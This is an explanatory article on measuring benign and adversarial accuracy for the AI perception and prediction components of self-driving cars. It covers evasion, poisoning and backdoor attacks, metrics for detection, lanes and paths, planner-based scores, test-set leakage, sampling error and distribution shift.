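# Adversarial and benign accuracy as measures of vulnerability in the AI components of autonomous vehicles

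## What benign and adversarial accuracy measure

Benign accuracy is the share of test cases that a learned component of a self-driving car gets right when nobody is attacking it. Adversarial accuracy is the share it gets right when an attacker has tampered with its inputs, its training data, or both. The gap can be wide. For example, a sign classifier that reads 98 of 100 ordinary photographs correctly may read fewer than 40 of them correctly after someone alters them to mislead it. Researchers also call benign accuracy clean, natural or standard accuracy, and they usually call adversarial accuracy "robust accuracy" when the attack is on inputs.

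### The driving system and its learned components

An autonomous vehicle divides driving among several layers of software. Localisation finds the car's position and heading on a digital map. Perception detects and interprets lanes, signs, pedestrians, other vehicles and the rest of the car's surroundings. It includes prediction, which forecasts where other road users will go next. Planning uses the car's position, the traffic rules, traffic signals and these forecasts to choose a path and a speed. Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. In the review *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (European Transport Research Review), Fernández Llorca et al. (2025) add a human interface layer, which communicates with passengers and people outside the car, and a system management layer, which supervises the whole system. They judge that AI plays a predominant role in localisation,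 perception, planning and the human interface, a somewhat smaller one in control, and only a circumstantial one in system management.

An AI component here is a learned model that does one job within these layers, such as recognising signs or predicting paths. Much of the research on attacks concerns perception, partly because strangers can put things in front of a vehicle's sensors. A sign classifier is the simplest example because its label is either right or wrong. Path prediction needs a different score because a predicted path is hardly ever exactly right.

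A model learns to tell a stop sign from a yield sign from examples, rather than from a rule that developers write. Developers collect images, label each one correctly, and let an algorithm adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. These labelled images are the training set. Developers then run the finished model on a separate collection, the test set, and measure its accuracy, which is the number of right answers divided by the number of cases. They use separate images because a model can do well on its training images by memorising them, which would reveal little about how it will handle new signs on the road. The test set represents those new signs only to the extent that it resembles the traffic the car will meet.

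### What an attacker may alter

Fernández Llorca et al. use this ordinary notion of accuracy, measured on a test set, for both scores. Adversarial accuracy is the accuracy when an attacker tries to lower the component's performance by altering training data, test data or both. Benign accuracy is the accuracy when no attacker is present. They also point out that performance can drop without an attacker when the test data differ from the training data, as may happen when a car moves beyond recorded scenes and meets unfamiliar weather or another car that behaves unexpectedly.

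"Test data" is ambiguous here. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "testing data control" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for an attacker who adds changes to the samples that a model receives after deployment. On that reading, test data are whatever the finished model sees in use: the camera frame of a real sign on a real street. In a laboratory the words usually mean the stored test set. An evaluator takes the stored images, alters copies of them as an attacker might alter the inputs in use, and scores the model on the copies. The stored set then serves as a stand-in for the street. (Somebody who secretly corrupted the stored files would spoil the measurement and leave the car as it was, which is a matter of file security.)

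Three kinds of attack recur throughout the subject:

- An evasion attack alters what a finished model sees so that it errs.
- A poisoning attack alters training data so that the resulting model errs.
- A backdoor is poisoning that makes a model err only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present.

The 2025 definition includes the words "or both" because of backdoor attacks. The attacker plants a trigger in some training examples, for instance by pasting a small patch onto images and changing their labels, and must later show the deployed model the same trigger. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

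Some attacks change neither benign nor adversarial accuracy. Fernández Llorca et al. define a security vulnerability as any potential for malicious activity that alters a component's behaviour or leaks data from it. Accuracy measures only the effect on behaviour. A thief who copies a model, or recovers private footage from it, exploits a vulnerability in that sense, but the model still reads signs as well as before.

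### The formulas

Write $f$ for the model, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the test images and $y_i$ for the correct label of image $x_i$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and for 0 when it is false. Benign accuracy is an average of these ones and zeros:

$$A_{\text{benign}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give this formula as "standard accuracy" in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) defines the underlying quantity as the probability that the model correctly classifies a new case from the same source as its training data. The average over a test set estimates this probability. With 10,000 independently drawn images and a score of 98%, the estimate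 has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points.

Under evasion, the attacker may replace image $x_i$ with any member of a set $S(x_i)$, which contains every version of the image that the rules of the test allow. Adversarial accuracy averages the worst result within each set:

$$A_{\text{evasion}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

The minimum is 1 if the model labels every version in the set correctly, and 0 if it mislabels even one. Researchers usually describe the set by a perturbation budget, a limit on how far the attacker may alter an input. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), for example, the attacker may shift each colour value in the image by at most 8 on a scale of 255, a change that people often cannot see.

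Adversarial accuracy under evasion cannot exceed benign accuracy so long as "no change" is among the attacker's options. In that case the original image $x_i$ belongs to $S(x_i)$, and the worst result over a set can never be better than the result for one of its members:

$$\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]\;\le\;\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

An image that the model already misreads counts as a failure in both scores, because the attacker can leave it unchanged. Adversarial accuracy therefore can't exceed benign accuracy on the same set of images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) likewise states that the error under attack is never below the natural error, and that the two are equal when the attacker's budget is zero.

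Adversarial accuracy is guaranteed not to exceed benign accuracy only if the attacker can leave an image unchanged. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a set of test images for attacks with printed patches, measures robust accuracy after pasting a patch onto every image at a random position and angle, without searching for the worst placement. A patch could occasionally turn a wrong answer into the right one, so robust accuracy could in principle be higher than benign accuracy, though this is unlikely with an effective patch. The guarantee therefore applies to the worst-case formula, but not to every measure called "robust accuracy".

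The worst case is also hard to find because the set $S(x_i)$ contains far too many images to try. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that for common kinds of budget the exact computation is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible for all but small problems), even for a neural network with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack, which searches for a version of each image that fools the model, and count the images on which the search fails. As *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, this yields an upper bound on the true score, and a stronger attack tightens the bound by finding more errors. A weak search can therefore only make the model look more robust than it is, whereas sampling error can make benign accuracy too high or too low.

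Under poisoning, the test images stay as they were and the model changes. Let $D'$ be the altered training data and $f_{D'}$ the model that results from training on them:

$$A_{\text{poisoning}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f_{D'}(x_i)=y_i]$$

This is the score for one act of poisoning. A worst-case version would take the lowest score over every $D'$ that the attacker could produce. NIST describes the attacker's search as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one problem is nested inside another. The attacker chooses poisoned examples to do the most damage, and the damage depends on the model the victim gets by training on them. In principle, the attacker has to train a new model to test each candidate $D'$, whereas an evasion attacker can probe one finished model repeatedly. For a backdoor, the attacked image also carries the trigger, so $f_{D'}(T(x_i))$ replaces $f_{D'}(x_i)$,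 where $T$ adds the trigger.

Adversarial accuracy is less strictly tied to benign accuracy under poisoning than under evasion, because the two are measured on different models. A poorly executed poisoning attempt, or chance in training, could make $f_{D'}$ slightly more accurate than the model trained on the original data.

The terms are also used a little loosely. Taken literally, the 2025 definition makes any score of a poisoned model an adversarial accuracy. Yet Fernández Llorca et al. also write of the "high benign accuracy" of backdoored models, meaning their accuracy on inputs without the trigger. This second usage is more practical, because an auditor who receives a finished model can make sure that the test images are clean but may be unable to find out whether the training images were. A benign accuracy of 98% therefore describes how the model handles unaltered inputs and does not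 show whether anyone tampered with its training.

### A worked example, and the attack success rate

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 sign images and a classifier labels 9,800 of them correctly, for a benign accuracy of 98%. An evaluator then runs an evasion attack on those 9,800 images and causes the classifier to mislabel 5,880 of them. The 200 images it mislabeled before the attack still count as errors.

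| Before the attack | After the attack | Images | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3,920 | 39.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 5,880 | 58.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 200 | 2.0% |

Adversarial accuracy is 39.2%, since the classifier still labels 3,920 of the 10,000 images correctly after the attack. Papers on attacks often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the intended error. Here the attacker wanted any wrong label and attacked only the 9,800 images that the classifier had labeled correctly. The attack succeeded on 5,880 of them, so the rate is 60%.

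Either figure follows from the other. Let $C$ be the number of images that are right before the attack and $B$ the number that the attack breaks. Then $C-B$ images are right afterwards, and

$$A_{\text{adversarial}}=\frac{C-B}{N}=\frac{C}{N}\left(1-\frac{B}{C}\right)=A_{\text{benign}}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

With the numbers above, 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.392. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the same identity.

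Neither factor in the product can substitute for the other. A classifier with a benign accuracy of 49% and an attack success rate of 20% would also have an adversarial accuracy of 39.2%. It would resist attacks far better on the signs it classifies correctly, but it would misclassify about half of all signs even without an attack. *RobustBlack* uses the attack success rate because robust accuracy reflects both a model's initial performance and its resistance, which makes it harder to study the attacks themselves.

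The identity holds when both figures come from the same images and the same attack, the success rate counts only images the model got right before the attack, any wrong answer counts as a success, and images the model got wrong before the attack stay wrong after it. Published figures do not always meet these conditions, and the conversion then produces errors that are easy to miss.

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) defines the success rate as the number of broken images divided by all $N$ test images. In the example, this definition gives a success rate of 58.8%, which is subtracted from the benign accuracy of 98% to get an adversarial accuracy of 39.2%. Multiplying 98% by (1 − 58.8%) would wrongly give 40.4%. However, the paper computes its reported success rates on 1,000 randomly chosen images that the defended models had classified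 correctly, so the number of test images and the number of correctly classified images are the same. A reader who had only the formula would therefore use subtraction, which is the wrong conversion for those reported rates.

According to *RobustBlack*, subtracting the attack success rate from 100% gives the adversarial accuracy only if the model's accuracy without attack is 100%. For the classifier in the example, the subtraction gives 40%, which is close to the true figure. For a component with a benign accuracy of 80% and the same success rate, it also gives 40%, but the true figure is 32%.

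The attacker's aim makes a larger difference. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "yield" on every stop sign. *ImageNet-Patch* counts a success only when the patch moves the prediction to the intended class. Suppose that 3,000 of the 5,880 broken images get the label the attacker wanted and the other 2,880 get a different wrong label. The targeted success rate on initially correct images is then 30.6%, and the product gives an adversarial accuracy of 68%, even though the classifier is right on only 39.2% of the images. A component can therefore have a low targeted success rate and still misclassify most images, because the rate excludes errors the attacker did not intend. *ImageNet-Patch* also allows top-k scoring, which accepts an answer if the label is among the model's k best guesses. With k above one, the same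 image can count as both a correct answer and a successful attack if the correct label and the attacker's label are both among those guesses.

The last condition concerns the 200 images that the component got wrong before the attack. If the evaluator altered these too and the component happened to get 50 of them right, a plain count of correct answers would give 3,970 out of 10,000, or 39.7%. The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of initial errors, so it matters more for a component that performs poorly without any attack.

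### Sampled cases and chosen cases

A classifier can mislabel a stop sign as "yield" because snow covers part of it, or because somebody has put black and white stickers on it, a form of attack that researchers have demonstrated on a sign classifier. The rest of the driving system receives the same wrong label in both cases, and nothing in the output distinguishes an accident from an attack. This may be part of why, as Fernández Llorca et al. report, many engineers regard evasion as more of a performance issue than a security problem.

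Benign accuracy weights a condition such as snow by how often it occurs, whereas adversarial accuracy measures performance when an opponent can apply that condition to any sign. If 100 of the 10,000 test images show snow-covered signs, in proportion to the snow on the roads where the car will drive, and the classifier misreads half of the 100, snow lowers benign accuracy by half a percentage point. If an opponent can pack the same snow onto any sign, and it would fool the same classifier on half of all signs, adversarial accuracy against this opponent is about 50%.

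*RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for image classifiers, makes the same distinction within one set of rankings. For ordinary image corruptions, it averages a model's performance over corruption types and severities. For attacks, it uses the model's worst-case performance within the allowed set of changes to the image.

An adversarial accuracy of 39.2% is therefore the share of signs on which this attacker would fail if it tried every one. It doesn't measure how often anyone attacks, so it doesn't predict that the car will misread 61 signs in 100. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that an error on a random input and an error on an input that an adversary chose can also differ in impact, to a degree that depends on the domain. The difference could be large on the road, because an attacker can choose the one stop sign that guards a blind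 junction. Conversely, the guide notes that where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, a defence that lowers benign accuracy at all may be unacceptable.

The attacker chooses the inputs used to measure adversarial accuracy, so the measure is defined only for a given threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the classifier in the example, adversarial accuracy falls from 98% to 0% as the attacker's budget for changing the image grows from zero to unlimited. It reaches 0% because an attacker who can replace the whole image can always supply one that the classifier mislabels.

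An unlimited budget makes the test meaningless, because it allows an image to be changed into a picture of a yield sign, for which "yield" is the correct label. *RobustBench* uses budgets small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example: an altered image for which the model's prediction differs from its prediction for the original image, from the correct label of the original image, or from the correct label of the altered image. For an accurate model and a small change, the three definitions nearly always agree. With heavy stickers or thick snow they can disagree, and an evaluator then has to decide whether a sign that no human could read still has a correct label.

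Adversarial accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, while a black-box attack uses at most its outputs. Fernández Llorca et al. expect real attackers on cars to be limited to black-box attacks, since manufacturers keep their components proprietary, but they want auditors to have white-box access so that tests cover the worst case. The same component can therefore score low in an audit and higher against likely attackers, and both scores can be correct.

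Fernández Llorca et al. find no scientific consensus on what the attacker may change in threat models for autonomous cars. Some threat models limit how many pixels the attacker may change, which describes something like graffiti, while others limit how much any pixel may change, which describes a faint change over the whole image. Neither limit works well for lidar, which senses its surroundings with laser pulses, and lidar researchers consider what object an attacker could consistently add to the scene. Two careful laboratories can therefore publish very different adversarial accuracies for the same sign classifier, and the figures contradict each other only if the laboratories used the same threat model.

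## Choosing the score and the test set for a driving component

Plain accuracy suits sign classification but few other driving tasks. A detector returns a variable number of boxes, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and a path predictor outputs a series of coordinates. Each task has its own usual score, and the choice of score can change which model looks more robust. There is no common standard for choosing a score for tests under attack. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) outlines datasets, metrics and protocols for such tests, but only as a direction for future research.

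### A score for each task

An object detector draws a box around each vehicle, pedestrian or other object it finds. Accuracy has no clear meaning here, because nobody can count the correct "nothing here" answers for all the empty places in a scene. Evaluators instead match the detector's boxes to the labelled ones. A matched box is a true positive (TP), a box with no real object behind it is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a box is a false negative (FN):

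$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Suppose a detector reports 90 boxes in scenes that contain 100 vehicles, and 81 of the boxes match real vehicles. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 81%. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and raising the confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as this threshold varies. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all object classes.

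Matching needs a rule too. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, follow the KITTI driving benchmark and require an overlap of 70%. Overlap here means intersection over union (IoU), the region two shapes share divided by the region they cover together. Take a car 4 m long and 2 m wide, and a predicted box of the right size that sits too far forward. At 0.70 m too far the IoU is 0.702 and the box is a hit. At 0.75 m the IoU is 0.684, and the same box now counts as a phantom and the car as missed. The nuScenes Detection Score, which belongs to a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, matches boxes by the distance between centres, because a small error can bring a pedestrian's overlap down to zero. It then gives mAP half the weight and divides the other half among five average errors $e_k$ of the matched boxes, in position,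 size, heading, speed and attributes:

$$\text{NDS}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\text{mAP}+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_k)\bigr)\right]$$

Segmentation is usually scored by the IoU of each class, calculated over pixels. Pixel accuracy is misleading when the class is thin. If lane lines cover 2% of an image, a model that finds none of them still labels about 98% of the pixels correctly. *RMT-PPAD* (2025), a paper on a multi-task perception model, reports that earlier studies published recall for lane lines under the name "pixel accuracy". A model can reach 100% recall by labelling the whole road as lane line, but its IoU would be low because the extra pixels enlarge the union.

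Some systems predict a steering angle directly from the camera image. Evaluators square the difference between the predicted and recorded angles in each frame and average the squares over all frames. An error of 20° in one frame out of 100 gives the same mean squared error, 4, as an error of 2° in every frame, although a passenger would notice the difference.

For path prediction, average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted positions $\hat p_t$ and the actual positions $p_t$, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last point:

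$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_T-p_T\rVert$$

Many predictors output several candidate paths. *DriveMamba* (2026) scores them in the usual way, with minADE and minFDE, which measure the error of the best candidate, and with the miss rate, the share of cases in which no candidate comes close enough to the true path. These scores are lenient because a predictor with the true path among its six candidates does well even if it gives that path the lowest probability.

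### The same score with and without an attacker

The adversarial version of any of these scores uses the same cases, labels and scoring rule as the benign version, but either the inputs are attacked or the model is trained on poisoned data.

| Task | Benign score | What an attacker may try | Adversarial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign classification | Accuracy | Cause a wrong label | Accuracy on attacked images |
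| Object detection | mAP | Hide objects or add phantoms | mAP on attacked scenes, with precision and recall |
| Segmentation | IoU per class | Erase or move road and lane pixels | IoU per class on attacked images |
| Steering | Mean squared error | Push the angle to one side | Mean squared error, with the average signed error |
| Path prediction | ADE and FDE | Bend the predicted path | ADE and FDE on attacked inputs |

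For an error such as ADE the worst case is the largest value, so a maximum replaces the minimum in the formula for adversarial accuracy:

$$\text{ADE}_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\text{ADE}\bigl(f(x'),y_i\bigr)$$

An attacker can't minimise mAP one image at a time, because it is computed from a single ranking of all the boxes in the test set. The evaluator has to choose a substitute goal for each image, such as hiding every vehicle, and then compute mAP over all the attacked images. Two attacks could leave the detector with the same mAP but affect driving differently. Hiding vehicles lowers recall and might cause a collision, while adding phantom objects lowers precision and might cause needless braking.

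Percentage drops in different scores are not comparable. In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) attacked a lane detector called SCNN. On the same outputs, its accuracy fell by about a third, from 89% to 58%, while its F1 score fell by nearly two thirds, from 75% to 28%. In lane detection, accuracy is the share of sampled points on a lane line that the detector places within 20 pixels of the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for whole lines, and a line counts as found only if its accuracy exceeds 85%. A line whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% therefore no longer counts as found when F1 is calculated.

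Percentage changes are even harder to interpret for displacement errors, which have no upper limit. An ADE that grows from 0.5 m to 1.5 m has risen by 200%, but this does not mean the predictor has lost 200% of its accuracy. Similarly, a 30% fall in a detector's mAP does not show that the detector is more fragile than a path predictor whose ADE rose by 20%. Drops are comparable between models that share a score, a test set and a threat model.

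### Lane scores and lane keeping

Sato and Chen asked whether conventional lane detection scores reflect how well a car stays in its lane. They used four pretrained detectors, one for each main approach. SCNN classifies every pixel, UltraFast picks one pixel per image row for each line, PolyLaneNet fits a polynomial curve, and LaneATT adjusts straight candidate lines.

Sato and Chen's reference measure is the largest distance between the car and the lane centre during one second of simulated driving. In each of 20 steps, the detector finds the lane lines, the controller from OpenPilot (an open-source driver-assistance system) chooses a steering angle, and a simple motion model moves the car. The simulation then warps the recorded camera frame to match the car's new position. They also devised a per-frame score that needs less computation. It uses the detector for a single frame, after which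 the car steers along the true lane centre.

No dataset had both lane labels and driving records, so they labelled the lanes in 100 one-second clips from an existing collection of drives, 2,000 frames in all. For the attack, they inserted a 3.6 m wide, 36 m long patch that resembles dirty road, starting 7 m ahead of the car. They optimised it to shift the detected lane left in 50 clips and right in the other 50.

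| Detector | Accuracy, benign → attacked | F1, benign → attacked | Deviation, benign → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 → 0.68 | 0.84 → 0.31 | 0.21 m → 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.92 → 0.60 | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.18 m → 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.13 | 0.20 m → 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.14 | 0.21 m → 0.72 m |

Without an attack, PolyLaneNet's accuracy was 11 to 15 points below the other detectors', yet it kept the car about as close to the centre. Under attack, it had the smallest deviation but the lowest F1, so a buyer choosing by F1 would have rejected it.

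Sato and Chen then correlated the scores with the deviation for each detector. In the benign clips, the correlations ran from −0.57 to −0.65 for accuracy and from −0.55 to −0.60 for F1. Deviation is an error, so the correlations as printed mean that better lane scores went with smaller deviations. Sato and Chen read them the opposite way, as a sign that progress on the conventional scores may have made driving worse. Accuracy tracked the deviation about as closely as their own per-frame score, whose correlation averaged 0.59. A correlation within one detector also can't show whether newer detectors drive worse than older ones.

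This relationship nearly disappeared under attack. The correlations for accuracy ranged from −0.27 to 0.08, and only three of the eight for accuracy and F1 were statistically significant. The per-frame driving score, by contrast, correlated with the deviation at 0.93 to 0.97. The conventional scores still correlated poorly with the deviation when other pixel and line thresholds were used. Sato and Chen point out that a car can stay centred when the detected lines are more than 20 pixels off, if they run parallel to the real ones, and that nearby points matter more for steering than distant ones.

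The ranking of the detectors is less reliable than the weak correlations. When Sato and Chen trained the four models further on 100 other clips from the same collection, SCNN had both the highest accuracy under attack (0.67) and the smallest deviation (0.52 m, against 0.54 m for PolyLaneNet). PolyLaneNet now had the best F1. The correlations under attack stayed close to zero, so lane accuracy was still a poor guide to how far the car would drift under attack.

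The simulation covers one second at the recorded speed, with one controller, synthetic camera frames and a lane centre derived from human driving. The patch was also designed to move the detected lane, so an attacker who tried to lower accuracy directly might push SCNN's below 0.68.

### Scores that weigh errors by their effect on planning

Detection has a similar problem, since mAP gives the same penalty for missing a distant parked car as for missing one that brakes just ahead. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) trained a neural planner and ran it twice on each scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the objects the detector found. Their score, PKL, adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the two runs' predicted positions for the car over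 the next few seconds. A perfect detector scores zero. When they showed people scenes in which PKL and the standard metrics gave conflicting results, people agreed with PKL's result 79% of the time.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL and mAP agree overall but disagree at higher speeds, at intersections, in dense traffic, in rain and at night. For one detector, mAP was 0.49 when the car was stationary and 0.51 when it moved very slowly, while PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. The detector was about equally accurate in both conditions, but its errors affected the planner about ten times as much when the car was moving.

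Schreier and colleagues tested which detection scores predict better driving, rather than relying on intuitive appeal. They ran 16 detectors in a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. The nuScenes score had a correlation of 0.85 with the simulator's driving score, compared with 0.81 for average precision. Two scores based on how far the planner's path shifted did worse, at 0.78 and 0.70. The best predictor of collisions was average precision with more weight on nearby objects, at 0.96. The study used a single planner, did not include PKL and did not test any attacks. The lane results give reason to doubt that such correlations would hold under attack.

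Later papers propose scores with other weightings. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) compares the planner's costs as well as its final path, which reveals phantom objects that nearly change the plan. *LSM* (2024) proposes a safety score for detected lanes and drivable corridors and reports results from three virtual scenarios. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) computes average precision only over visible objects that are relevant to the plan.

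Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score errors in physical units, using the speed a car would lose by braking for a phantom object, the hardest braking a missed object would require, and the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. On nuScenes, one system produced fewer phantom cars than another (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more total speed loss. The paper's filter does not account for lanes, however, and roughly 90% of the missed cars rated critical were not in the autonomous car's path. The researchers therefore recommend using the scores to find cases to examine, and advise against using them to certify safety.

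Scores for the car's own planned path need the same scrutiny. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found that displacement error did not correlate significantly with simulated driving performance across seven planners (−0.36). A score built from rules about collisions, road limits and progress correlated at 0.90 across eight. But Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, show that this rule-based score gives no weight to driving direction. In 42 matched pairs of paths, the wrong-way version travelled 8.8 m against traffic on average, and its score differed by about 0.00002. Developers who optimise a planner for a score may therefore lose good driving behaviour that the score doesn't measure.

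### Building the test set

A camera that records 30 frames a second captures the same stop sign dozens of times as the car approaches. If developers shuffle the frames and set a tenth aside for testing, almost every test image will have a near-duplicate in the training set, and a model can score well by memorising. The first remedy for this problem, called data leakage, is to assign each whole drive to either the training set or the test set.

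Separate drives can pass along the same street. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined two popular driving datasets whose standard splits separate training and test data by recording but not by place. In Argoverse 2, about 45% of validation samples and 42% of test samples lie within 5 m of a training sample, and nuScenes has more overlap. The paper is about models that draw road maps from sensor data, which can score well by recognising a location. Detectors for signs and lane lines may also do this, because those objects are fixed in place. Leakage inflates benign accuracy, and there is no reason to expect it to inflate adversarial accuracy equally, so it also distorts the gap between them. Splitting by place as well as by drive prevents this. A shuttle that will serve only one route is an exception, because its test set should include that route.

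Rare classes need their own figures. In tests by Kaul and colleagues, the detector BEVFusion had a recall of 56% for cars and 30% for trucks on Argoverse 2. It still missed 14 times as many cars as trucks because cars are so common, and a pooled recall would have been close to the figure for cars. mAP helps by giving each class equal weight, but it still hides which class is weak, and an attacker can choose to target that class. Both scores should be reported for each class, along with the number of cases.

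Wrong labels limit how accurately a test can measure a classifier's errors. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 99%, and the set can't confirm an error rate of 0.1%. *RMT-PPAD* argues that the lane labels in earlier tests were unfair to the models, and widens the labelled lines before scoring. A classifier with high benign accuracy gets few unaltered images wrong, so somebody can check the misclassified ones by hand before any attack begins.

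Benign and adversarial accuracy should be measured on the same cases. Attacks are slow, so an evaluator may run one on only 1,000 of 10,000 images. The adversarial accuracy should then be compared with the benign accuracy on those 1,000, since they may be easier or harder than the rest. For poisoning, the clean and poisoned models should be tested on the same clean images.

### Sampling error and dependent frames

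Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 3,000 independent images. Its true error rate $p$ may still be above zero. The chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^{3000}$, and the highest rate that would produce one at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

A classifier that makes no errors on 3,000 independent test images could still have an error rate of up to about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. For a camera running at 30 frames a second, or 108,000 frames an hour, that is up to about 108 wrong frames in every hour of driving. These could be scattered or could form 3.6 seconds of continuous failure. To lower the limit to one wrong frame an hour, the classifier would need to label about 324,000 independent images without an error. For a rare class with only 60 test images, the upper limit is about 5% even if the classifier labels them all correctly.

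When there are errors, the standard error of the error rate $p$ over $N$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With 60 errors in 3,000 images, the measured rate is 2% and the 95% interval is about 1.5% to 2.5%. The same formula applies to adversarial accuracy, but the interval then reflects only the random sampling of images and does not account for a weak attack.

All of this assumes independent images, but frames from one drive are not independent because they share the same signs, light and road surface. An error in one frame tends to recur in the next. Kaul and colleagues describe a phantom object that lasted 39 consecutive frames and a real vehicle that a detector missed for about 16 seconds. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames cover only 100 seconds of driving.

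A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent images that the sample is worth. If the frames come in clips of $m$ frames, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors within a clip, then

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If a component makes no errors on 3,000 frames from 100 one-second clips and $\rho$ is 0.5, the frames are equivalent to about 194 independent images, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. If $\rho$ is 1, each clip counts as one image and the limit is about 3%, or about 3,200 wrong frames an hour. A test without errors cannot be used to estimate $\rho$, so it is safer to count clips, or whole drives if the clips within a drive resemble each other. Counted this way, Sato and Chen's 2,000 frames are at most 100 cases.

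When the component makes errors in a test, evaluators can use a bootstrap to calculate a 95% interval for its score. They draw whole drives at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original test, then recompute the score. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Zhu and colleagues do this by scene and by log (one continuous recording), and compute changes on paired cases. The method also works for mAP, which has no simple formula for its standard error, and for the difference between benign and adversarial scores. It can't make up for having very few drives in the test set, though, and it returns an interval of zero width after a test with no errors.

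## Measuring benign accuracy when traffic differs from the recordings

A 95% interval around a benign score accounts only for the random choice of test cases, not for changes in the traffic itself. After release, a car may meet conditions that were missing from the developers' recordings, and its components may then make more mistakes even though nobody is attacking them. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

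Weather and light are the most obvious reasons that traffic differs from the recordings. Fog, rain and snow weaken a lidar's laser pulses, reflect some of them back as clutter and leave fewer points on each object (*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, 2026). Road layouts, sign designs and vehicles vary from place to place. A manufacturer may also install the same software in a taller car, whose cameras view the road at a steeper angle. The mix of objects changes too, since a university town has more bicycles than a motorway. The car may also meet situations that the recordings don't contain. Gupta and Passerone list approaching emergency vehicles, jaywalking and unplanned construction zones.

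### Changes in inputs, frequencies and right answers

These causes affect the score in different ways. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct answer and $P$ for how often something occurs. The traffic a car meets is then a distribution over pairs of inputs and answers, which can be split up in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. A stop sign under snow is still a stop sign, but the model was trained on few images like it. Measuring the effect requires new images, which people can label by the same rules as before.

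In label shift, the class frequencies $P(y)$ change but each class looks the same as before. A classifier's recall $R_y$ for each class then stays the same too, so an evaluator can calculate the new accuracy without any new images:

$$A_{\text{new}}=\sum_y P_{\text{new}}(y)\,R_y$$

Suppose a classifier gets 99% of ordinary signs right and 80% of roadworks signs. If roadworks signs go from 2% to 20% of all signs, its accuracy falls from 98.6% to 95.2%. Changes in traffic are harder to account for with detectors, because their precision also depends on how common the objects are. A vehicle detector that produces 81 correct boxes and 9 false ones has a precision of 90%. On roads with a tenth as many vehicles but the same number of false boxes, its precision would be about 47%.

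In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. A round sign with a red border and the number 50 means 50 km/h in France and 50 mph in Britain. A component that learned speed limits in France would interpret the British sign as 50 km/h with high confidence, and testing it on French data would not reveal the error.

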